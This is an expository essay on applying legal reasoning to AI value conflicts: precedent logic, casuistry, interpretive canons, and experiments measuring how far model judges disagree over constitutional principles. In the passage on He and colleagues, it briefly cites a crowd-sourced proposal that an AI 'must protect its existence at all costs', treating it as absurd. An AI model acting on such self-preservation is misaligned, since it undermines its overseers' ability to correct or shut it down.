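The same problem arises when a program combines moral considerations instead of opinions. In Baum and Slavkovik's example, a program must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph that shows a naked child. Protecting children favours removing the post, while public access and the historical record favour leaving it up. A program that chooses the option with more considerations in its favour will leave it up. If any serious objection can veto an option, both options may be ruled out.

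Voting rules can matter just as much. Suppose the clinic's committee has three members who rank three possible policies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Tell the truth | Decline all questions | Lie for patients |
| Member B | Decline all questions | Lie for patients | Tell the truth |
| Member C | Lie for patients | Tell the truth | Decline all questions |

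Two of the committee's three members prefer telling the truth to declining, two prefer declining to lying, and two prefer lying to telling the truth. If the committee first votes between truth and declining, truth wins and then loses to lying. If it first votes between declining and lying, declining wins and then loses to truth. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the policy.

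The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without being influenced by a third, and avoid giving one person all the power. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to justify the rule they choose and let other people challenge it. They do not conclude that developers should stop combining opinions.

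They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some decisions belong to particular people, whatever everybody else prefers. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want their phone to block nude images, even if most users would allow them. It seems equally natural to let the father decide who knows about his illness and to let his daughter decide whether other people may deceive her. If both had that power, he could veto telling her the truth and she could veto lying to her, so the assistant would again have no permissible answer.

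## Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

The clinic's committee may never agree on a policy about patients' secrets, but its members may still agree on what to do in one family's case. They could record that decision and compare the next family's case with it. Moral theologians and common-law courts have worked this way for centuries without first agreeing on a theory of when lying is wrong.

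### Casuistry

*Casuistry* is moral reasoning that starts from the circumstances of particular cases rather than from a general theory. Theologians and lawyers used the name from the fourteenth to the seventeenth century (Feng, Chen and colleagues, *Case Repositories*, 2023). The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with an American national commission on research with human subjects. The commissioners had very different religious and professional backgrounds, but they usually agreed about which experiments were acceptable, even though they disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about particular cases than about the principles that might justify them.

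A casuist begins with *paradigms*, cases so clear that hardly anyone disputes them. The casuist compares the new case with each paradigm, and moves from these to less clear cases by changing the circumstances a little at a time.

One paradigm for the assistant might be the case of a carer who has given the father the wrong drug and, to avoid blame, tells his daughter that all is well. Nearly everyone condemns that lie. Another might be the case of a carer who has promised to keep a surprise party secret and tells the daughter that nobody is planning anything. Most people would not object to that lie, though Kant would. The assistant's lie resembles the party lie because the assistant gains nothing by it and the secret belongs to the father, but it resembles the drug lie because the daughter would make serious decisions based on a false belief.

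A casuist would next look for cases between the party and the father's illness. A patient might want to keep his illness from his daughter for two days until a test result arrives, for a week until she has sat an examination, or permanently. The two nurses might both accept a lie for two days, hesitate over a week, and disagree about permanent secrecy. They would still have settled the two-day case, which their principles left open, and learned that the length of the deception matters to both of them.

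Casuistry has a bad name partly because of how it treated lying. Some casuists held that a speaker could avoid lying by silently adding words that made a false sentence true. The assistant could say "he is not ill" and add in thought "in any way that I may tell you about". Blaise Pascal ridiculed such reasoning in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). Jonsen and Toulmin reply that he attacked the abuse of a good method. That is fair, but the abuse came easily, because a casuist can move from keeping silent to speaking ambiguously to adding words in thought, and each step looks small.

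### How one decision binds the next

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, must compare new cases with earlier ones. A *precedent* is an earlier decision that constrains how a court decides later, similar cases. Suppose the clinic's committee adopts the same practice, and its first case concerned a man with heart disease. He planned to tell his son at the weekend, and a carer had promised him that the son would not find out before then. When the son asked on Thursday, only a lie would keep the secret, so the carer lied. The committee ruled that she had acted rightly, because she had promised.

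This decision has three parts. The *facts* are the promise, the need for a lie and the patient's plan to speak to his son within days. The *outcome* is that the carer was right to lie. The *reason for the decision*, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, is that she had promised.

When the committee considers the daughter's case, it has three options. It can *follow* the precedent and approve the lie. It can *distinguish* the precedent by pointing to a difference between the cases that justifies another result. Or it can *overrule* the precedent by declaring that the first decision was wrong and is no longer binding. Lower courts cannot overrule higher ones, but any court can distinguish a precedent.

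A court that could distinguish earlier cases however it liked would not be bound by them. Joseph Raz described two limits. The later court may change the earlier rule only by adding conditions that narrow it, and the narrowed rule must still support the result in the earlier case. The committee could therefore change "keep a promised secret, even by a lie" to "keep a promised secret, even by a lie, unless the illness is hereditary", provided that the man's heart disease was not hereditary. It could not add "only if the patient is close to death", because the man was not, and the new rule would no longer support the decision about him.

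Lawyers argue about such differences in a regular pattern. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how CATO, a 1990s program that taught law students to argue from cases, divided this pattern into three turns. One side cites a precedent. The other side distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, an equally relevant case that went the other way. The first side then distinguishes the counterexample or plays down the difference. The night nurse might cite the case of the man with heart disease. The day nurse could answer that the man was about to tell his son anyway. The night nurse could reply that the father has written his daughter a letter to open after his death, which serves the same purpose. The program's pattern leaves the two sides to make the moral judgement of whether a letter is a good enough substitute for a conversation.

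### Ranking the reasons

John Horty, whose work on default rules appeared earlier, has also given a precise account of how precedents bind. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), he argues that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, rather than as making and modifying rules. His logic of defaults left the ranking open, but here it comes from earlier decisions.

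Horty describes each case by its *factors*, facts that favour one side or the other. Four factors are enough for the clinic:

- *promise*: a carer promised secrecy (favours keeping the secret)
- *soon*: the patient will tell the relative himself within days (favours keeping the secret)
- *lie*: only a lie would keep the secret (favours telling)
- *heredity*: the illness is hereditary (favours telling)

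A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. When a court decides a case, it states a reason for the winning side, and the decision ranks that reason above every reason for the losing side that was present. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out the definition. If *X* is the set of facts, *R* the stated reason, *U* any reason for the losing side and *V* any reason for the winning side, then

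U < V if and only if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

The second condition lets *V* contain more than the stated reason, since extra support does not weaken a reason that was already strong enough. Later courts must keep the ranking consistent, so they may not decide a case in a way that reverses how an earlier decision ranked two reasons.

In the case of the man with heart disease, the facts were {promise, soon, lie} and the stated reason was {promise}, so the decision ranks {promise} above {lie}. The daughter's case lacks "soon" because her father has no plan to tell her, which leaves {promise, lie}. The committee could rule in favour of the truth only by giving {lie} as its reason, which would rank {lie} above {promise} and contradict the precedent. The assistant must therefore lie. It can learn this in seconds by looking up the earlier decision, whereas a hearing would have given the secret away.

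The father's case is weaker than the precedent because he will not be telling his daughter soon, but the committee is still bound because it did not rely on that factor in the earlier case. If it had given {promise, soon} as its reason, it would have ranked only the two factors together above {lie}, and could now decide either way. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes an alternative, the *result model*, which ignores stated reasons. Under this model, a precedent binds only if the new case has every factor that supported the earlier result and no additional factor against it. The father's case lacks one of the supporting factors, so the result model would leave the committee free.

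Now suppose that the father's illness is hereditary. The facts are {promise, lie, heredity}, and the committee has several possible rulings:

| Ruling | What it would rank higher | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, because of the promise | Promise above lie and heredity together | Yes |
| Tell the truth, because secrecy takes a lie | Lie above promise | No |
| Tell the truth, because the illness is hereditary | Heredity above promise | Yes |
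| Tell the truth, because of both | Lie and heredity together above promise | Yes |

The new fact allows the committee to distinguish the precedent but does not require it to. A member who simply thinks that carers should not lie cannot give that as the reason for distinguishing it, since the committee has already ranked that principle below keeping a promise.

The choice between the last two rulings affects later families. If the committee cites heredity alone, staff will have to inform the next daughter whose father has a hereditary illness, even if she has not asked and nobody needs to lie to her. If it cites both heredity and the lie, that case remains open. A careful committee would therefore give the narrower reason unless it had thought about daughters who do not ask.

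According to *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint*, Horty argues that his ranking permits exactly the same decisions as the method of narrowing rules, but he prefers the ranking because it explains more. The paper objects that formal versions of the narrowing method treat all precedents alike, even though American courts treat a higher court's decisions differently from their own.

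### When the precedents conflict

Real collections of cases often contain conflicting decisions. Suppose that another panel at the clinic once considered a hereditary illness, with the facts {promise, lie, heredity}, and ruled in favor of telling the truth solely because keeping the secret would require a lie. That panel ranked {lie} above {promise}, while the first committee ranked {promise} above {lie}. A rule requiring later decisions to keep the whole ranking consistent would now forbid every decision.

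Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion to require only that a new decision add no new inconsistency. In the original case of the father and daughter, the committee may then decide either way, because the precedents already disagree about exactly that comparison. But suppose a patient has a hereditary illness and also plans to tell his daughter at the weekend, so that all four factors are present. The committee may still rule either way, but it may not rule for the truth by citing the lie alone. That would rank {lie} above {promise, soon}, contradicting the first precedent. The inconsistency would be new, because the second panel never considered a patient who was about to speak. To rule for the truth, the committee must cite heredity, alone or with the lie. To rule for secrecy, it must cite the patient's plan, alone or with the promise.

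Canavotto proves that every case has at least one permitted decision under this rule, and that a court never has to decide the same case both ways. Conflicting precedents therefore don't make everything obligatory, as conflicting duties do in standard deontic logic. The check is also practical for a machine. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but Canavotto's shortcut uses only the precedents and needs at most 150 comparisons when fifty have been decided each way.

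None of this settles the daughter's original question, because both answers are permitted. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* adds tie-breakers based on when each case was decided and which court decided it, which resemble the lawyers' maxims about later and higher law. The clinic could use them if, for example, the hospital's board had issued one of the two rulings and could bind the committee.

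### Judges and language models

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and language models have a similar task. Judges find patterns in past decisions and extend them to new disputes, much as models find patterns in their training data and extend them to new requests. The decisions or data may support several answers, and somebody has to guide the choice among them. Caputo draws on two legal theorists who disagree about how to guide it.

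In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that a judge should apply two tests, *fit* and *justification*. The judge lists possible interpretations of the precedents and discards any that do not match most of the important decisions or that state no principle of justice. From the rest, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's legal record in the best moral light.

Suppose that the committee approved the lie to the son of the man with heart disease and later ordered staff to tell a daughter about a hereditary illness. It could consider four interpretations of its own record:

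1. A promise to a patient always prevails.
2. Staff may lie to sons but not to daughters.
3. Patients decide who knows about their illness, unless somebody else needs to know to protect their own health.
4. Staff may deceive a relative only for a few days.

The first interpretation does not fit the second decision. The second interpretation fits both decisions but states no principle of justice. The third and fourth pass both parts of the test. If the father's illness is not hereditary and he never wants his daughter to know, the assistant should lie under the third and tell the truth under the fourth. Horty's account excludes the fourth, because the first committee cited the promise and not the patient's plan to speak soon. Dworkin's judge need not accept the stated reason, and so has to decide which interpretation is morally better. The night nurse would choose the third and the day nurse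 the fourth.

Dworkin accepted that judges balance the values behind this choice differently. He called it "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis" (quoted in Caputo). At that point his judge is like Ross's moral agent, who must perceive which duty is weightier, except that the test of fit has already removed some of the judge's options.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that judges should avoid such questions when they can. People who disagree about morality can often agree on the result of a case and on a modest explanation for it, which Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Both nurses might accept that a daughter should know about a hereditary illness before she has children, the day nurse because lying is wrong and the night nurse as an exception that prevents serious harm. They can record the decision and a modest explanation, that a relative's own health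 was at stake, without settling their deeper dispute. The method helps them less when an illness threatens nobody else, because then they disagree about the result too.

Caputo matches Dworkin's two tests to two stages of training. Fit corresponds to *pretraining*, when a model learns patterns from a huge body of text, and justification to later training against written principles. He recognises that the first match is loose, since Dworkin's judge rejects patterns that express no principle of justice, and a model in pretraining does not. A court's decision also becomes a precedent, with reasons that later courts must follow or distinguish, whereas a model's answer to one daughter has no effect on its answer to the next unless a developer stores and uses it.

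Caputo recommends combining principles with cases. Developers would show people cases where principles conflict and look for outcomes that people accept despite starting from different principles. Those outcomes would serve as fixed points for the model. He also wants higher-level principles for choosing between conflicting values, but does not claim to know how best to train a model on them. He calls for experiments on both ideas.

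### Experiments with case-based methods

In 2023, Feng and colleagues designed a way to collect such cases, using legal advice as their example. They began with 33 questions, many from an online forum. One came from a company that makes mobile games and sells its users' data. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five ways an AI system might respond, from refusing to giving a specific answer, and discussed which facts would change their preference. For the games company, these facts included whether any users were children and what kind of data it collected. GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question by changing one such fact at a time. In the final stage, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was, on five-point scales.

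The same process could produce useful variations on the patient's case by changing whether the illness is hereditary or how long the father wants to wait. Feng and colleagues proposed a way to build a collection but did not test whether it improves a model's decisions. Caputo, who wrote much of his essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the same research group, reports that nobody had yet used the approach to train a model.

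*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; final version 2025) reports a test of decisions based on precedents. Thirty-five people from three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were. One group of these raters had only seen toxic posts, and the other had also been targets of them. Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw the 15 past cases worded most like the new one and marked which were good precedents, and a program then derived the decision from those precedents. Chen and Zhang also gave both tasks to language models of the time.

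They counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one the group itself had made. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points:

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
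| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less in the last community because its moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments.

Participants who had marked precedents also gave their own final decision, which did not have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The gain in those groups therefore appeared only when the marked cases determined the result. The AmItheAsshole community was again the exception, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than those based on rules.

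This is good evidence that binding precedents can make decisions match a group's past practice, but not that the practice was right. A community that had removed comments unfairly would score highly by continuing to do so. Also, people doing the tasks had to apply one standard consistently, whereas the assistant has to choose between two principles that both clearly apply.

### Bad beginnings

A system of precedent sometimes requires people to follow decisions they think are wrong, and the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah regarded this as its defining feature. If the day nurse joins the committee after the ruling about the man with heart disease, she has to accept its ranking of promises above lies even if she would have voted against it. Hobbes would have let her ignore it, since he thought that no number of wrong judgments could bind a later judge to repeat them. Common-law courts can correct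 a mistake by overruling it, but each time they do, people have less reason to rely on other precedents. In the early 1990s Sunstein listed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion, among the fixed points of American law, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

The order in which cases arrive can affect decisions as much as anyone's opinion of the cases. Suppose the father's illness is hereditary, his case is the committee's first, and the committee orders staff to tell his daughter because keeping his secret would require a lie. That decision ranks {lie} above {promise}, so if the next family has no hereditary illness, staff must still tell the truth. If the committee instead hears the case of the man with heart disease first and cites the promise, staff must lie to the family with no hereditary illness. Narrower reasons reduce this effect but leave more cases undecided.

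### What makes two cases alike

Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so comparing them requires a standard of relevance. Sunstein accepts that analogy alone cannot provide this standard. In Horty's account, somebody lists the factors and assigns each to a side before the ranking begins. A committee member who wanted to avoid the precedent could propose a new factor in favour of telling the truth, such as that the daughter had asked twice. Formally, this would distinguish the case as well as heredity does. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who defend following rules as written, doubt that courts with such freedom are constrained at all. A court can answer that asking twice is trivial, but it then relies on a judgement about relevance that did not come from precedent.

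In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), for example, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman in a state institution, partly by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. In both, the state imposes a medical procedure for the public good. Caputo reports that Sunstein traces the mistake to a very general principle of public welfare, which Holmes did not test against other relevant cases. That is plausible, but somebody still had to see that losing the ability to have children makes the two procedures morally different, which a list of similarities would not have shown.

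Case-based methods for AI have the same problem earlier, when cases are collected or retrieved. Caputo objects that Feng and colleagues let experts choose which facts to vary, so differences the experts overlook never enter the collection. He would generate the variations from principles the public chooses. Chen and Zhang select cases by the similarity of their wording. Such a search might place a case involving a son and a heart condition far from one involving a daughter and cancer, even though the moral facts are identical. A person or a model can then choose only among the cases the search has found.

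*Moral particularists* raise a deeper doubt, because they deny that moral judgement depends on general principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, their best-known defender, argues that a fact can favour an act in one case and count against it in another. *The Shape of Ethics* (Barrish 2018), a thesis that Dancy supervised, gives the example of pleasure. Giving somebody pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but a torturer's enjoyment seems to make torture worse. Other facts affect whether something is a reason at all, or how strong a reason it is. For instance, if the father obtained the promise by pretending that he had only a cold, the promise may give the assistant no reason to lie.

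The fact that an illness is hereditary can also be a reason either for or against disclosure. The committee treated it as a reason to tell the daughter about her father's illness. But if she had told her own doctor that she never wanted to know about any inherited risk, it would be a reason not to tell her. An assistant that applied the committee's ranking would tell her anyway.

Horty's logic of defaults can accommodate some of this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which uses that logic to guide a learning agent, distinguishes fixed priorities from variable ones, which depend on further reasons in the situation. Variable priorities can represent a promise that binds less because of how the father obtained it. If a fact counts for an action in one case and against it in another, somebody has to write another rule, such as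 "if the illness is hereditary and she does not want to know, keep it from her", and give it a higher priority. The particularist will reply that there is always another fact that needs such a rule.

Barrish thinks particularists in turn need to explain why honesty matters so much more often than the colour of someone's shoelaces, and accepts principles as useful guides with exceptions. Precedents can be guides in the same sense. A casuist who compares whole cases can notice that this daughter does not want to know, whichever way heredity counted in earlier cases. But without a fixed list of factors, nobody can prove that the casuist's new decision is consistent with the old ones, and the night nurse and the day nurse may each find that the precedents support her.

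## Rules of interpretation, and where interpretation has to stop

If the nurses can read the same precedents in opposite ways, the clinic might do better to write its principles down, though the nurses would soon disagree about what "Be honest with relatives" and "Keep patients' confidences" require. Courts have the same difficulty with statutes, and lawyers have developed second-order norms for interpreting them. These norms can narrow a disagreement, but people can also disagree about how to interpret the norms.

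### Open texture

H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but competent speakers may disagree about roller skates, a bicycle or a toy car with a motor. A general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled uses, but also borderline cases where the wording does not determine whether the rule applies. Hart called this *open texture* in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

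Hart thought that better drafting could reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not foreseen. The council that banned vehicles wanted a quiet park. It may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, in which case the official at the gate has to decide.

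Hart concluded that judges sometimes make law. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he still held this view in the postscript to the 1994 edition, where he wrote that the law is incomplete and that judges fill its gaps with a "limited law-creating discretion".

The word "honest" has an open texture too. Telling the daughter that her father is well is a core case of dishonesty. But suppose the clinic gives relatives a phone app that shows "no new messages" while the father's file fills with test results. The handbook was written with carers' statements in mind, and it does not settle whether an app can be dishonest.

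The patient's case is not borderline, so open texture does not cause the conflict. Rules of interpretation still matter, because a reader can remove the conflict by interpreting one of the two sentences more narrowly.

### Text, purpose and canons

Lawyers disagree about how to interpret a rule. *Textualists* ask what its words would convey to a reasonable reader. *Purposivists* ask what problem the rule was meant to solve, and choose the reading that best solves it. On a textualist reading, a carer who declines to answer the daughter keeps the confidence because she has repeated nothing, so the handbook allows a refusal, though the promise to the father did not. On a purposivist reading, if the rule is meant to let patients control who knows about their illness, a refusal defeats that purpose, and the assistant can follow the handbook only by lying.

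Purpose is easier to identify in some cases than in others. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, distinguished the aims a legislature consciously had from the uses courts later find for an old statute. Committee reports and debates are evidence of conscious aims, but they are little help in deciding whether an 1840 statute about "vehicles" covers cars. A court then has to ask what the words can mean in the new situation. The purpose of principles written for AI systems is even harder to identify because, as He and colleagues point out, developers usually leave no record of their deliberations.

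Courts also use narrower rules, called *canons of construction*. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner collected dozens of them in *Reading Law* (2012). These five are typical:

- *General terms:* give general words their general meaning. "Relatives" includes cousins.
- *Omitted case:* do not stretch a rule to matters it does not address. A rule about relatives does not cover neighbours.
- *Negative implication:* a list excludes what it leaves out. "Tell spouses and children" means that staff need not tell a brother.
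- *Surplusage:* assume that every word does some work. If staff must be "honest and open", openness must require something that honesty does not.
- *Harmonious reading:* read the provisions of a text so that they are compatible.

A reader can apply the canon of harmonious reading to the patient's case by narrowing either of the two sentences to make them compatible. But the canon gives no reason to prefer one narrowing to the other, and Richardson's method of specification has the same problem.

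Sometimes a court refuses to apply a rule. The *absurdity doctrine* allows it to disregard or modify a provision that would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse. If the handbook forbade staff to tell anybody about a patient's condition, a court would not apply it to a nurse who told the surgeon. Under the *void for vagueness* doctrine, a court strikes down a rule too unclear to guide people or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the United States Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies partly on this ground. Under a third doctrine, a court gives effect to neither of two truly contradictory provisions adopted together. This doctrine does not fit the handbook, because carers can obey both sentences on most days.

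He and colleagues suggest that developers could screen proposed principles in similar ways. Their examples come from an exercise in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI should follow. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The absurdity doctrine might apply to one proposal, that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". A principle that asked for the "most worthwhile" response might be too vague.

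Other proposals were that an AI should always be "intensely honest" and that it should always take people's feelings into account. A developer who treated these as contradictory and struck out both would solve the assistant's problem, but the assistant would then have no reason to be honest with the daughter or to spare her father's feelings, even in the many cases where it could do both.

### Measuring disagreement

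How far do interpreters really disagree about such principles, and do canons help? He and colleagues tested this with language models as the interpreters. Each interpreter reads a conversation and judges whether the AI's response complies with a rule. If a share *p* of the interpreters says that it complies, the disagreement about that conversation is the *entropy* of the judgements:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

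Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees. With twelve interpreters, a 6–6 split gives 1 bit, the maximum, and an 11–1 split gives about 0.41. With five, a 4–1 split gives 0.72.

The rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and has since revised. He and colleagues rewrote 56 of its principles as requirements. For example, "choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom" became "your response must support and encourage freedom". The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. Five openly available models acted as judges: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma family and one of Meta's Llama models.

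For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to universal equality. The average entropy for that rule was 0.81, higher than if exactly one judge had dissented every time. They disagreed in 86% of conversations on a rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Even on the rule they agreed on most, about freedom of thought and expression, they disagreed in 21%.

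Rewriting the principles probably caused some of this disagreement. Anthropic's original principles compared two responses, and a judge can often say which of two supports equality more. It is much harder to say whether a response that corrects a spreadsheet formula, on its own, "clearly recognises" a right to equality. The figures therefore show that short abstract requirements are a poor basis for judging ordinary conversations, but they may overstate how unclear the principles were as Anthropic used them.

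He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told all the judges to follow the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods (textualism, purposivism and ten canons) on 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy.

| Rule | No method given | Most helpful method | Least helpful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (textualism) |
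| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplusage) | 0.71 (three canons tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (purposivism, harmonious reading) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonious reading) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

Most methods reduced disagreement, and the few increases are small enough to be due to chance. No method was best for every rule, and negative implication helped most with two of the rules but least with a third. A method can also make judges disagree where they had agreed. For the rule on humanity's benefit, He and colleagues compared how much each method reduced entropy in the conversations that had divided the judges with how much it raised entropy in the others. Only the surplusage canon produced a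 larger reduction than increase.

He and colleagues looked at conversations where textualism and purposivism led a model judge to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict it gave when no method was specified. All five models leaned towards the broader, purposivist reading overall, but this varied by rule. Most of them, for example, read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly. A developer who doesn't specify a method of interpretation therefore gets the model's default for that rule.

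### Rewriting the rules

A legislature can amend a statute that courts keep reading differently, and He and colleagues also automated this step. They ran one judge, a Qwen model, under each of the twelve methods, which gave them twelve interpreters. A smaller Qwen model then rewrote five rules on which these interpreters disagreed. In one version, the smaller model received three disputed conversations and proposed ten rewrites per round, and the program kept the one that produced the least entropy. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for agreement among the interpreters and partly for staying close to the original text.

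| Original rule | Entropy | Selected rewrite | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates them | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
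| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

The entropy of 0.265 in the first row is equivalent to one dissenter out of twelve disagreeing in 64% of conversations, which falls to 7% after the rewrite.

The first rewrite made interpreters agree more because the new rule requires less. A soup recipe contains nothing against torture, so a strict reader could find that it breaks a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture. The recipe doesn't promote torture either, so it plainly satisfies the new rule.

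Rewriting a rule can change what it means, so He and colleagues asked seven people whether each rewrite had changed the meaning substantially. Every rewrite in the table passed, because most of the seven thought it had largely kept the original meaning. The test is rough with so few people. The rewrite about not promoting or condoning torture passed, but a version from another training run, which told the model not to "encourage, condone, or express approval of" torture, failed.

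The process without reinforcement learning went wrong more obviously. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Nearly all seven people objected. The rule is still clear in one respect, because any two readers can agree on whether a response contains a song.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Interpreters can agree on a bad rule or share a mistake about a good one. A clinic could bring the entropy of its handbook close to zero by telling staff to say that every patient is well. He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee what the rule-maker intended, and note that reasonable people sometimes value ambiguity. The people who wrote the handbook may have chosen "be honest" because they could agree on nothing more exact, and hoped that later readers would work out the details when they dealt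 with actual families.

Rewriting a rule so that one set of interpreters agrees on it may still leave another set divided. The rule on equality divided the five models more than any other rule, but the Qwen model's verdicts on it hardly changed from one canon to another. Canon and model are therefore at least partly separate sources of disagreement, and He and colleagues tested their rewrites only for disagreement between canons.

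These experiments also examined one rule at a time, so they could not detect conflicts between rules. In the patient's case, even if the entropy were zero for each principle, the two principles together would still not determine what the assistant should say.

### Choosing a method of interpretation

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* places this kind of experiment in a wider programme that uses law to guide AI systems in three ways. Legal rules supply content that public institutions have already debated and adopted, legal methods of interpretation can guide a system's reasoning, and legal institutions can serve as models for relationships of trust. The paper presents compliance with law as a lower bound. A system that obeyed the law could still act badly, because many moral questions fall outside it.

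In this scheme, a developer who wants a system to follow the law has to choose how it will interpret legal rules, as well as which country's law applies. In the paper's example, a system's instructions include "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who owns some anonymous social media accounts. A narrow reader could say that nothing public is private. The paper suggests that the system should look at similar earlier cases and ask what the instruction was for, which points towards refusing. It also proposes that institutions could require such systems to justify how they interpreted an instruction.

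That last proposal would be useful at the clinic. If the assistant had to record why it took "keep patients' confidences" to rule out a refusal, the committee could read the record the next morning and correct the interpretation. The choice of interpretive method is harder to defend as a neutral technical decision. In the patient's case, it determines whether the handbook requires a lie, so whoever picks purposivism for the assistant makes a moral choice on the father's behalf. *Legal Alignment* does not recommend one theory of interpretation, and it concedes that the law's tools only partly solve the problem of unclear and inconsistent rules.

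### Opposed canons and the regress

Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, gave the classic demonstration of how little canons settle. He claimed that there are two opposing canons on almost every point, and he arranged them in pairs, as the thrust and parry of a fencing match. Four of his pairs run roughly as follows:

| Thrust | Parry |
|---|---|
| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | Courts may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. |
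| A statute copied from another country or state brings its settled interpretation with it. | Courts may reject that interpretation if its reasoning is unsatisfactory. |
| A statute that creates a new penalty does not apply to past acts. | A statute that provides a remedy may apply to past acts if justice requires it. |
| If a statute states its aim distinctly, there is nothing to interpret. | Courts may look for the real aim behind the stated one. |

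Llewellyn thought the law usually allows several correct answers, so he did not conclude that judges were cheating. A lawyer has to persuade the court of one answer by means other than the canon, above all by showing that the answer makes good sense of the situation. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees this sense so clearly that arranging the authorities to support it is almost automatic.

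Some of the pairs are less opposed than they look. A penalty and a remedy differ, so the third pair conflicts only over a statute that provides both. One could read other pairs as a rule and its exception. The first pair is harder to reconcile, because it restates the dispute between textualists and purposivists. Llewellyn's appeal to good sense does not help the nurses choose a side, since they disagree about what makes sense.

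The nurses might adopt a further canon for when purpose overrides text, such as "Follow the text unless the result would be absurd." They would then have to decide what is absurd. The night nurse thinks it absurd that a rule protecting confidences should let a daughter learn everything from a carer's refusal to answer. The day nurse sees nothing absurd in a rule that stops short of requiring lies. A definition of "absurd" would contain more general words that they could also disagree about. Hart made the same point about canons in general. They are rules stated in general terms, so they have an open texture and cannot provide for their own interpretation.

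If applying a rule always requires interpreting it first, and every interpretation rests on another rule, the result is a regress, and nobody can ever apply a rule.

### Following a rule without interpreting it

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that something must be wrong with the assumption that produces the regress. His argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) can be set out in five steps:

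1. A teacher shows a pupil how to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way.
2. The teacher can explain that he meant "add two each time". But the pupil could take this to mean "add two up to 1,000, and four after that". He can reinterpret any further explanation as well.
3. So if following a rule always required an interpretation, some interpretation would make any number agree with the rule, and some other interpretation would make it conflict.
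4. The words "correct" and "incorrect" would then have no application. But they do have one, since 1,004 is a mistake.
5. There must therefore be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. It shows in what people do in actual cases, when they follow the rule and when they go against it.

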